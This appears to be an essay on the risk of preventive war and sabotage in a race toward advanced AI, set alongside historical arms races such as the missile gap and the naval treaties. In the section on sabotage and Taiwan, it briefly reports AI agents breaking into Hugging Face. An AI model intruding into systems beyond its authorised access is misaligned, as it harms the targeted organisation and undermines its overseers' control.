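A country with nuclear weapons has much less to fear from a rival's AI if those weapons would still work. Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that they almost certainly would. He gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. America's huge advantage in wealth and weapons has not even given it a noticeable ability to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Economic growth from AI would only add to an advantage that already achieves very little.

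To escape a nuclear deterrent, a state would need either to destroy its enemy's weapons before launch or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them before launch would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If an attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would work only 37 per cent of the time. Real plans have backups, but the defender can add decoys. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success, so a leader told that an attack had a 99 per cent chance of working would have little reason to believe it.

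A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could disconnect those systems from outside networks and use printed codes.

Near-perfect missile defence would face similar problems, because an enemy could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices when traffickers smuggle in huge amounts of drugs. He also points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

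A lagging state can respond to a threat to its deterrent by improving the deterrent. American missile defences, for example, seem to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop. Russia did not attack the defences. Developing new weapons is expensive and risky, but for a nuclear power it is usually far safer than a preventive war.

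Rendall and colleagues are less confident about superintelligence. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. They also object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon answers that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we imagine any ability that physics allows. His argument is more convincing for AI that is somewhat more capable than people than for AI that is vastly more capable.

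Whoever is right about superintelligence, a preventive attack has to happen before the rival gains its decisive advantage, while both sides' nuclear weapons would still work. A government that thought its deterrent was about to become useless would therefore have to risk nuclear retaliation now to avoid a danger that might never arrive.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely for this reason. He worries more that AI could make leaders doubt their deterrents, which might lead to costly new weapons and, in a crisis, make each side more afraid that the other was about to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force.

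### How likely is a war over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the variables that affect pressure for preventive war and applies it to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

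If the monopoly finding is right, the leading state might be more dangerous than the lagging one, even though the lagging state has more to fear. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might think it could protect itself from retaliation, whereas a lagging state would have to attack a stronger rival over technology that didn't exist yet. The lagging state could also come to fear an attack on its own laboratories, which would make falling behind seem even worse.

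Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give three reasons to doubt that a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI:

- **Disbelief.** Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.
- **Poor odds of success.** Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and destroying data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.
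- **Fear of retaliation.** It is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless.

Disbelief is probably the least durable of these. The US government now uses the term "super intelligence" when it announces chip rules, and METR has found evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The odds of success are likely to stay poor, because an attack that destroyed computers would leave most of the researchers and their knowledge intact. The attacker might gain only a year or two before having to strike again at a much angrier opponent.

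The threat of retaliation is the strongest reason to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack, but it doesn't rule out war. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

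Katzke and Futerman explain how a lagging nuclear power might convince itself that an attack was worth the risk. It might expect a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons to lead only to a limited war, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Non-nuclear options could make an attack *more* likely if they seemed safer. Katzke and Futerman accept the prize belief for the sake of argument, so their account is more useful for understanding what that belief could lead to than for judging how likely war is today.

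China may also do better to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them. Mueller points out that attacking those companies would then be counterproductive and spying on them would make more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that tries to get superintelligence for itself should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and they propose using the fear of such attacks to keep the peace. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted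 that it would become the default as countries realised what a monopoly on superintelligence could mean.

The proposal has some appeal because, unlike reassurance, it could deter a government that wants to dominate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint was worth 4. If the rival had an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving the racer with only 2, racing alone would be worth 3.5. A government that expected its rival to hold back would then do better to hold back too.

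Critics, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), question whether sabotage could provide the stability that its advocates expect. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would be attacking a country that had attacked nobody, based on its estimate of what the rival's AI might soon be able to do.

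AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have known much about DeepSeek's work before it released R1, which shows how easily governments can miss something important. They could also see danger where there is none. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of such cases but also in 20 per cent of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough is only about 17 per cent. That is still enough to justify covert sabotage in the illustration above, so the government would attack, even though its target would be harmless about five times in six.

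The proposal's main premise, as Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that superintelligence leads to world domination. A state that didn't believe this would have little reason to sabotage anyone, so its threats wouldn't be very credible. But if the proposal's advocates persuaded governments that the premise is true, they would also give them a stronger reason to race, which the deterrent is meant to prevent.

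Other researchers want to make attacks less rewarding. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Such resilience conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. But Mueller points out that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, and that a cheap attack may be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

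Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe quite well what states might want to do if they all accepted the prize belief. It is much less clear that the states' threats would keep the peace, because each side would have to judge correctly how close the other was to superintelligence and how it would respond to sabotage.

### Sabotage, cyberattacks and Taiwan

It takes a much weaker belief in a coming decisive lead to trigger sabotage than to trigger war. Mueller lists many possible targets besides data centres, including chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could corrupt software, bribe an employee or cut a power line. The victim might not know who was responsible, or even that there had been an attack, which makes it hard to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

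Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, shows that a state can sabotage a rival's programme without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the states it suspected of the attack. The United States or China could respond much more forcefully if either traced an attack to the other.

AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. The attacker that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be agents from OpenAI, another American company. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American laboratory in the same way, Washington might have mistaken an accident for a deliberate attack. Someone who already thought China would do anything to avoid losing the race would have been especially likely to make this mistake.

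Fearon thinks cyber warfare could have a mildly peaceful effect, because a government that suspects an enemy has got into its systems can't be sure any complicated operation will work. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a confrontation without suspecting that its enemy has already compromised its systems. Both effects are plausible. Cyberattacks might make leaders more cautious about planning a war but also make a crisis harder to control once it begins.

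A country could also slow a rival's AI by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan. Werner argues that Beijing might do this to try to halt AI development everywhere if it concluded that it could never build comparable models. American export controls reduce what China would lose, because they already limit its access to the best chips made in Taiwan.

However, an attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an imminent breakthrough, because it would cut off new chips but leave the data centres already in America running. An attack would make more sense for a government that expected to fall further behind over several years, although it would risk a war with the United States.

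The danger over Taiwan is greater because China has claimed the island since long before anyone worried about AGI, so fear of losing the AI race would only have to strengthen an existing motive for war. According to Rendall and colleagues, an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Mueller notes that either side might also attack the other's AI industry during a war that had begun over Taiwan itself.

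AI could affect such a war without overcoming anyone's nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to take the greater risk can win even if its army is weaker. If both governments thought that Taiwan's chips would determine who dominated the world, each would accept more risk than it would for the island alone.

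### What would make an attack more likely?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win. Hiding the project is already hard because large data centres are easy to see, so the danger depends mostly on whether rivals understand the stakes and whether they believe they can still win.

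Chinese policy documents still treat AI much like electricity or the internet. Clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself could change that, especially if Chinese leaders thought AI threatened their nuclear weapons. American talk of permanent dominance would make those signs more alarming, because such talk suggests how Washington might use its lead. In the illustration, that talk could lower *L* even if it did not change *p*.

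A larger American lead would also make it harder for China to believe it could catch up. Amodei and others want such a lead to give developers more time for safety, but a rival that thinks it is losing for good has more reason to attack than one that expects to stay only a few months behind. If the United States pulled far ahead, the RAND finding about monopolies would matter more. The United States would have an advantage to protect, and China might fear an attack on its laboratories. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer that neither attacked.

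## Have mistaken beliefs about a rival started real arms races before?

False beliefs about a rival strongly influenced two major American weapons programmes. The United States began the Manhattan Project to get an atomic bomb before Germany, which was barely trying to build one. In the late 1950s it hurried to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when it was actually ahead. Neither case fully shows a false belief provoking a rival into behaviour that seems to confirm it, because Germany never responded and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to build missiles. But the mistakes probably led to nuclear weapons being built sooner and in larger numbers.

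### The German bomb

Several of the physicists who first pressed for an atomic bomb were refugees from the Nazis, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain. They feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear peaked in mid-1942, just as American officials were deciding whether to move from research to production. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that "if the Germans know what we know" they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready.

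Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and might have started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped him argue for speeding up his own programme.

That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons, so it kept only a modest research programme on reactors. German scientists saw little danger in holding back because they thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. American scientists understood much the same physics but assumed that Germany was racing to build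 a bomb.

It was reasonable for the Americans to act on their belief in 1942, when it was still unsettled, but the belief became harder to defend later. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, partly because its agents could easily keep track of the physicist Werner Heisenberg and saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". That November the scientific head of the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German research, found that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. Groves apparently remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

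His caution made some sense, since overlooking a real German bomb would have been far worse than wasting money. But nobody can prove that a secret project doesn't exist, so the same argument could have justified continuing almost indefinitely.

By then the project also had another purpose, which was to build a weapon that might end the Pacific war. As early as June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had discussed with President Roosevelt how using the bomb against Japan would change the project's emphasis. American leaders still wanted the bomb for this purpose once Germany no longer seemed a threat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when the German threat that had justified the project disappeared.

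The American fear of a German bomb did not fulfil itself, because Germany did not respond to the Manhattan Project by racing to build one. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was meant to hide it from the Germans, and a government can't be provoked by a programme it doesn't know about. Heisenberg told fellow prisoners in 1945 that a Foreign Office contact had asked him about a rumoured American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In his first telling, he had answered that such a bomb was impossible. The Alsos mission found evidence against the fear that Germany was close to having a bomb.

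The Soviet Union did respond. Its spies passed on designs from Los Alamos, Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that without the American rush to build a bomb, the Soviets could not have stolen its secrets and built their own so quickly. This is convincing about the timing, but the Soviet Union might have built a bomb eventually anyway, because its physicists already understood fission and had started a small project during the war. American fear of Germany probably led to the Soviet Union getting the bomb some years earlier than it otherwise would have.

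### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers, and US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The following year, American intelligence predicted up to 500 Soviet bombers within four or five years. American analysts thought the Soviets would need roughly that many to attack the United States.

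CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory seemed to be making bombers in batches of five, but the Air Force's estimate required batches of ten.

The bomber forecast was already in doubt when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. They could do this because nobody had questioned the assumption behind both forecasts, that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to destroy America's.

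Later forecasts fell slowly. The table gives the forecasts for mid-1963. The first three come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, and the last comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast |
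|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Number later found | 91 | 91 |

The short-term errors were much worse. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, but Parkinson and Potter give the true number as four. The United States had about 40 operational ICBMs by then, according to a memoir by former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

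Soviet engineers had built a powerful missile, but it was enormous and used fuel that couldn't stay in the tanks for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently chose to deploy only a few and develop a smaller replacement. American analysts saw continued tests and reasonably expected a large deployment.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Unlike the frightened rival in the spiral model, he wanted his country to look more dangerous than it was, because he hoped to gain influence from missiles he didn't have. The same temptation exists in AI. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fake AI advances fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying them.

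### Who gained from the high figures

A large Soviet missile force would have justified a large American one, most of which the Air Force would have operated. In August 1960, the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 200.

All three services had access to most of the same evidence, so the gap between their estimates is a good sign that their interests influenced what they believed. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or Air Force took the Army and Navy's low numbers seriously, partly because those services so obviously stood to gain from them. It is sensible to discount a source for its motives, but in this case the lower figure was closer to the truth.

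Others benefited too. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a critic of President Eisenhower who wanted to be president himself, took Lanphier to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, in August. The agency had detected only six ICBM tests, and in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready. Lanphier could have concluded that the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong, but he insisted that there must have been more tests. A committee looked for them and found none.

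John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that he consistently misdescribed the trend. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office.

These motives don't prove dishonesty. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith and that little was known about Soviet forces at the time. Even the CIA's sceptics assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces. Self-interest probably mattered most when evidence was lacking, because each service could then choose the guess that suited it.

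### What the satellites changed

To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of it, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That plane was on its way to photograph Plesetsk, the site of the first operational Soviet ICBMs.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, as Bird and Bird note. The pictures were less sharp, but over the following year analysts used them to rule out one suspected site after another. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the US intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their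 estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The correction didn't convince everyone. Air Force intelligence still thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and ICBMs, had even argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Because they explained missing evidence as concealment, it would take a very large number of photographs to change their minds.

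### Why the American build-up continued

In November 1961, two months after the new estimate, the Kennedy administration set the planned American force at 1,200 ICBMs, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had objected that the plans relied on an exaggerated estimate and might encourage a Soviet build-up, but his argument had little effect.

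The United States had defensible reasons for building more missiles. The September estimate that found no missile gap also predicted that Soviet numbers would rise sharply after 1962, and it repeated the view that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said the United States had built its force to guard against what the Soviets were capable of building, without evidence that they planned to build it all. He acknowledged that the resulting American force was larger than the country needed.

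The case for more missiles also no longer depended on a Soviet lead. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in an influential 1959 article that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. He said that the important measure was how much would survive an attack, not how the two sides' missile totals compared. Someone persuaded by this could learn that the missile gap was imaginary and still want hundreds of well-protected missiles.

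After Sputnik, the government had already started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Cancelling them would have meant taking money from the Air Force and its contractors, soon after a president had won office promising to be stronger than his predecessor.

### Did the missile gap make itself true?

The Soviet ICBM force did eventually grow. An American estimate published by the Office of the Historian put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and a declassified estimate on The Black Vault put it at 1,527 in October 1972. The United States had stopped at 1,054. The Soviet Union was now ahead, at least in the number of ICBMs, so anyone who had warned of a missile gap in 1957 could claim to have been right.

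The missile gap therefore comes closer than the German bomb to being a false belief that started a real arms race. Americans wrongly believed they were behind in missiles and built more partly for that reason, and the Soviets later built more too. It is less certain that the Soviets were responding to the American build-up. McNamara thought they partly were, and this is plausible, because by 1962 the United States had a large lead in weapons that could reach its rival's territory. The Cuban missile crisis that October showed Soviet leaders how uncomfortable it was to be behind.

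But the Soviets had been working on their replacement missile since about 1958, three years before Kennedy's decision. Penkovsky called the gap a bluff, but he also warned that his country would eventually have many missiles because so much of its economy was working towards them. To apply Biggs's test, we have to ask what Moscow would have done if Washington had known the truth from the start. Moscow would almost certainly still have built hundreds of ICBMs, though it is much less clear whether it would have built 1,500.

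### Rivalry or domestic politics?

Scholars disagree about whether this kind of reaction explains arms races. On the action-reaction view, which McNamara's speech made famous, each side builds weapons because the other does. Others hold the domestic view, that armed services, companies and politicians want the weapons anyway and use the rival to justify them.

Wohlstetter (1974), who had earlier warned about vulnerable bombers, made the best-known quantitative challenge to the action-reaction view. He compared 51 American forecasts of Soviet strategic forces with what the Soviets later deployed. The Soviets exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. The overestimates of the missile gap lasted only a few years and were followed by a much longer period of underestimates. Wohlstetter also found that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply from its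 1956–61 level, whereas a simple spiral would have raised it as the Soviet force grew.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that exaggerated fears of Soviet numbers drove American policy throughout the Cold War, but weaker evidence against the idea that states react to what they believe about each other. A government that underestimates its rival's plans should spend less, so the low forecasts may help explain the falling budgets. The underestimates may also have been an overcorrection after the embarrassment of the missile gap. The Soviet buildup, which the study does little to explain, could have been a delayed response to high American spending in the late 1950s.

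The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* goes further, concluding that history since the late 1960s "disproves" the action-reaction account. That is too sweeping, because even if the Soviets kept building when America slowed down, American build-ups could still have made them build faster.

The domestic view explains the missile gap better than it explains the response to a feared German bomb. In 1942 there was no atomic weapons industry to lobby for contracts, and the scientists' fear of Hitler was enough to start the project. By 1957 the Air Force and its suppliers were large and experienced, and their preferred forecast survived the loss of its original evidence. The two views are compatible. A real rival makes a threat believable, while domestic interests affect which estimate a government accepts and how many weapons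 it buys.

### Corrections that come too late

In both cases the truth came out slowly. The Alsos mission reached its conclusion nearly two and a half years after Germany's decision in June 1942, and by then the huge American plants for making bomb material were already running. Nearly four years passed between the first forecast of 500 Soviet missiles and the estimate of September 1961. Building a new weapon takes about as long as finding out that the enemy doesn't have one, so a correction can easily arrive after the government has spent most of the money. A government that wants the truth to affect its decision has to look for it before construction starts. Groves didn't set up a group to gather intelligence on the enemy's atomic work until late 1943, more than a year after the United States had moved to production.

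A programme also gains supporters who want it for other reasons. Supporters came to justify the Manhattan Project by the war with Japan, and American missile forces by the need to survive a surprise attack. Some of the new reasons were good, which made the programmes even harder to stop. AI would probably be harder still to stop, because it also has paying customers. If American officials became convinced that China wasn't racing to superintelligence, companies would still want to finish their data centres.

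## What brought earlier arms races to an end?

Better information has rarely ended an arms race by itself. Disproving the missile gap, for example, didn't stop the American build-up. Lack of money and changes in leaders' goals have usually mattered more. Inspection has helped some agreements last, though others held for years without it.

### Britain outbuilds Germany

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, reasoned that Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power if Germany had a fighting chance against the Royal Navy in the North Sea (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*).

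At first Britain worried more about France and Russia. It turned its attention to Germany after German laws in 1906 and 1908 raised the building rate to three large ships a year and then four. Each side then came to fear things the other wasn't doing. Many Germans expected a surprise British attack, and British ministers suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction. In 1909 the ministers warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts (the new big-gun battleships and battlecruisers) by spring 1912, but it had only nine by then.

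Britain responded by ordering eight dreadnoughts in one year and raising taxes to pay for them. Germany couldn't keep up. Its wealthy landowners resisted an inheritance tax, and critics inside and outside the government argued that the money should go to the army, which faced France and Russia. Germany's planned building rate fell after 1911, and large increases for the army followed in 1912 and 1913. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26.

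Britain and Germany never reached an agreement, so there was nothing to verify. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin in February 1912 to seek one, but Bönker thinks such talks had no chance. Britain wanted to keep its clear naval superiority at a lower cost, and Tirpitz could block any deal that accepted that superiority.

According to Bönker, the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, and diplomats had learned to set it aside by then. But losing the race deepened German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, which encouraged the brinkmanship of July 1914. An arms race can end because one side can't afford it and still leave that side frightened enough to take dangerous risks.

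### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Japan and Britain began or planned another round of battleship building. All three had reasons to want to stop. Britain was in debt, Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), many of them unfinished. He also named the ships that Britain and Japan should scrap. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total capital-ship tonnage that each country could maintain through replacements. The official text, from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1924), gives these limits:

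- United States: 525,000 tons
- British Empire: 525,000 tons
- Japan: 315,000 tons
- France: 175,000 tons
- Italy: 175,000 tons

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. One of the hardest arguments was over the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the compromise was that Japan kept the ship, the United States finished two similar ones, and Britain got permission to build two new ones.

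Japan accepted three tons for every five American ones partly because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would hold back a much richer rival. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he expected the smaller American fleet to be less of a threat in the Pacific. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made Japan harder to attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for less than it was asking.

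The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they started a capital ship and how large it would be, and a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Countries could therefore count each other's battleships, but the weight of smaller ships was harder to check, and some countries secretly built cruisers above the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. The treaty also put no limit on the number of cruisers, so the competition moved to cruisers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers for the three largest navies. It also extended the ban on starting replacement capital ships to the end of 1936, according to the text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on NavWeaps.

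Japan ended the system openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. By then it had seized Manchuria, and officers who found the ratio humiliating had prevailed over those who agreed with Katō. The battleship limits had lasted nearly 15 years without inspectors, and they ended because a major signatory no longer wanted them.

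### From counting missiles to destroying them

By 1972 each superpower could count the other's missile silos with reconnaissance satellites. In May of that year Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors at two sites, because missile defenses on one side would give the other a reason to build more missiles. A five-year interim agreement froze land-based long-range missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. It allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

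The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads were inside a missile, and the interim agreement didn't limit warheads. The race to build launchers slowed, but the race in warheads sped up as both countries put several on each missile. The number of strategic warheads on each side more than doubled during the 1970s.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further by banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases, watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories.

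This calm lasted longer than the one after 1922, but it has mostly ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Gorbachev's beliefs or the Soviet economy?

Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union accepted such unequal terms in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, may have stopped believing that the West would attack and that more weapons made his country safer. Or the Soviet Union may have run out of money, in which case any leader would have had to do something similar.

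There is a strong case that economic strain pushed the Soviet Union to end the arms race. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the military took up a far larger share of the economy than in the United States, and the price of oil, the main Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. That October, before meeting Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that without a compromise the country would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its abilities.

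But exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain why Soviet policy changed. In November 1983, when the economy was already weak and the American build-up was at full speed, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks as new American missiles arrived in Europe. Gorbachev faced much the same pressure but made concessions. He paused the deployment of medium-range missiles in April 1985 and stopped nuclear tests in August, both before oil prices fell, and kept the test ban going for about 18 months although the United States continued testing. These early concessions also saved little money. Cutting the huge Soviet army would have saved far more than cutting medium-range missiles, and by CIA estimates Soviet military spending was still rising until about 1988.

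Reagan moved before Gorbachev did, however. In January 1984 he said publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to restructure the missile talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over.

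*Explaining the End of the Cold War* (Suri, 2024) gives weight to leaders as well as to economic and social change. The timing supports this view. Economic decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to seek relief from the arms race, but they could have cut the army quietly or waited for a friendlier American president. Gorbachev's changed view of the West better explains why he made unequal cuts and let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases.

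Washington was slow to change its own view of Moscow. In *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), Alan Collins examined whether Gorbachev's concessions had ended a security dilemma. In *Reply* (1999), a response to a critic, Collins wrote that many Americans suspected a trick. The Reagan administration seems to have accepted Soviet concessions without reciprocating and credited its own toughness for them, and in early 1989 George H.W. Bush's administration was still offering only "status quo plus". Years of concessions that required Soviet sacrifices did not quickly overturn the belief that Moscow was hostile, because people who held that belief could take each concession as proof that pressure worked.

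The critic, Jason Ralph, thought that the United States would not fully reciprocate Gorbachev's military concessions until the Soviet Union became more liberal at home. If he is right, Chinese restraint on AI might do little to reassure Americans while the Communist Party rules. Collins replies that Washington worked with authoritarian governments throughout the Cold War. That is true, but most of those governments were allies or too weak to threaten the United States.

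### Osgood's arms race in reverse

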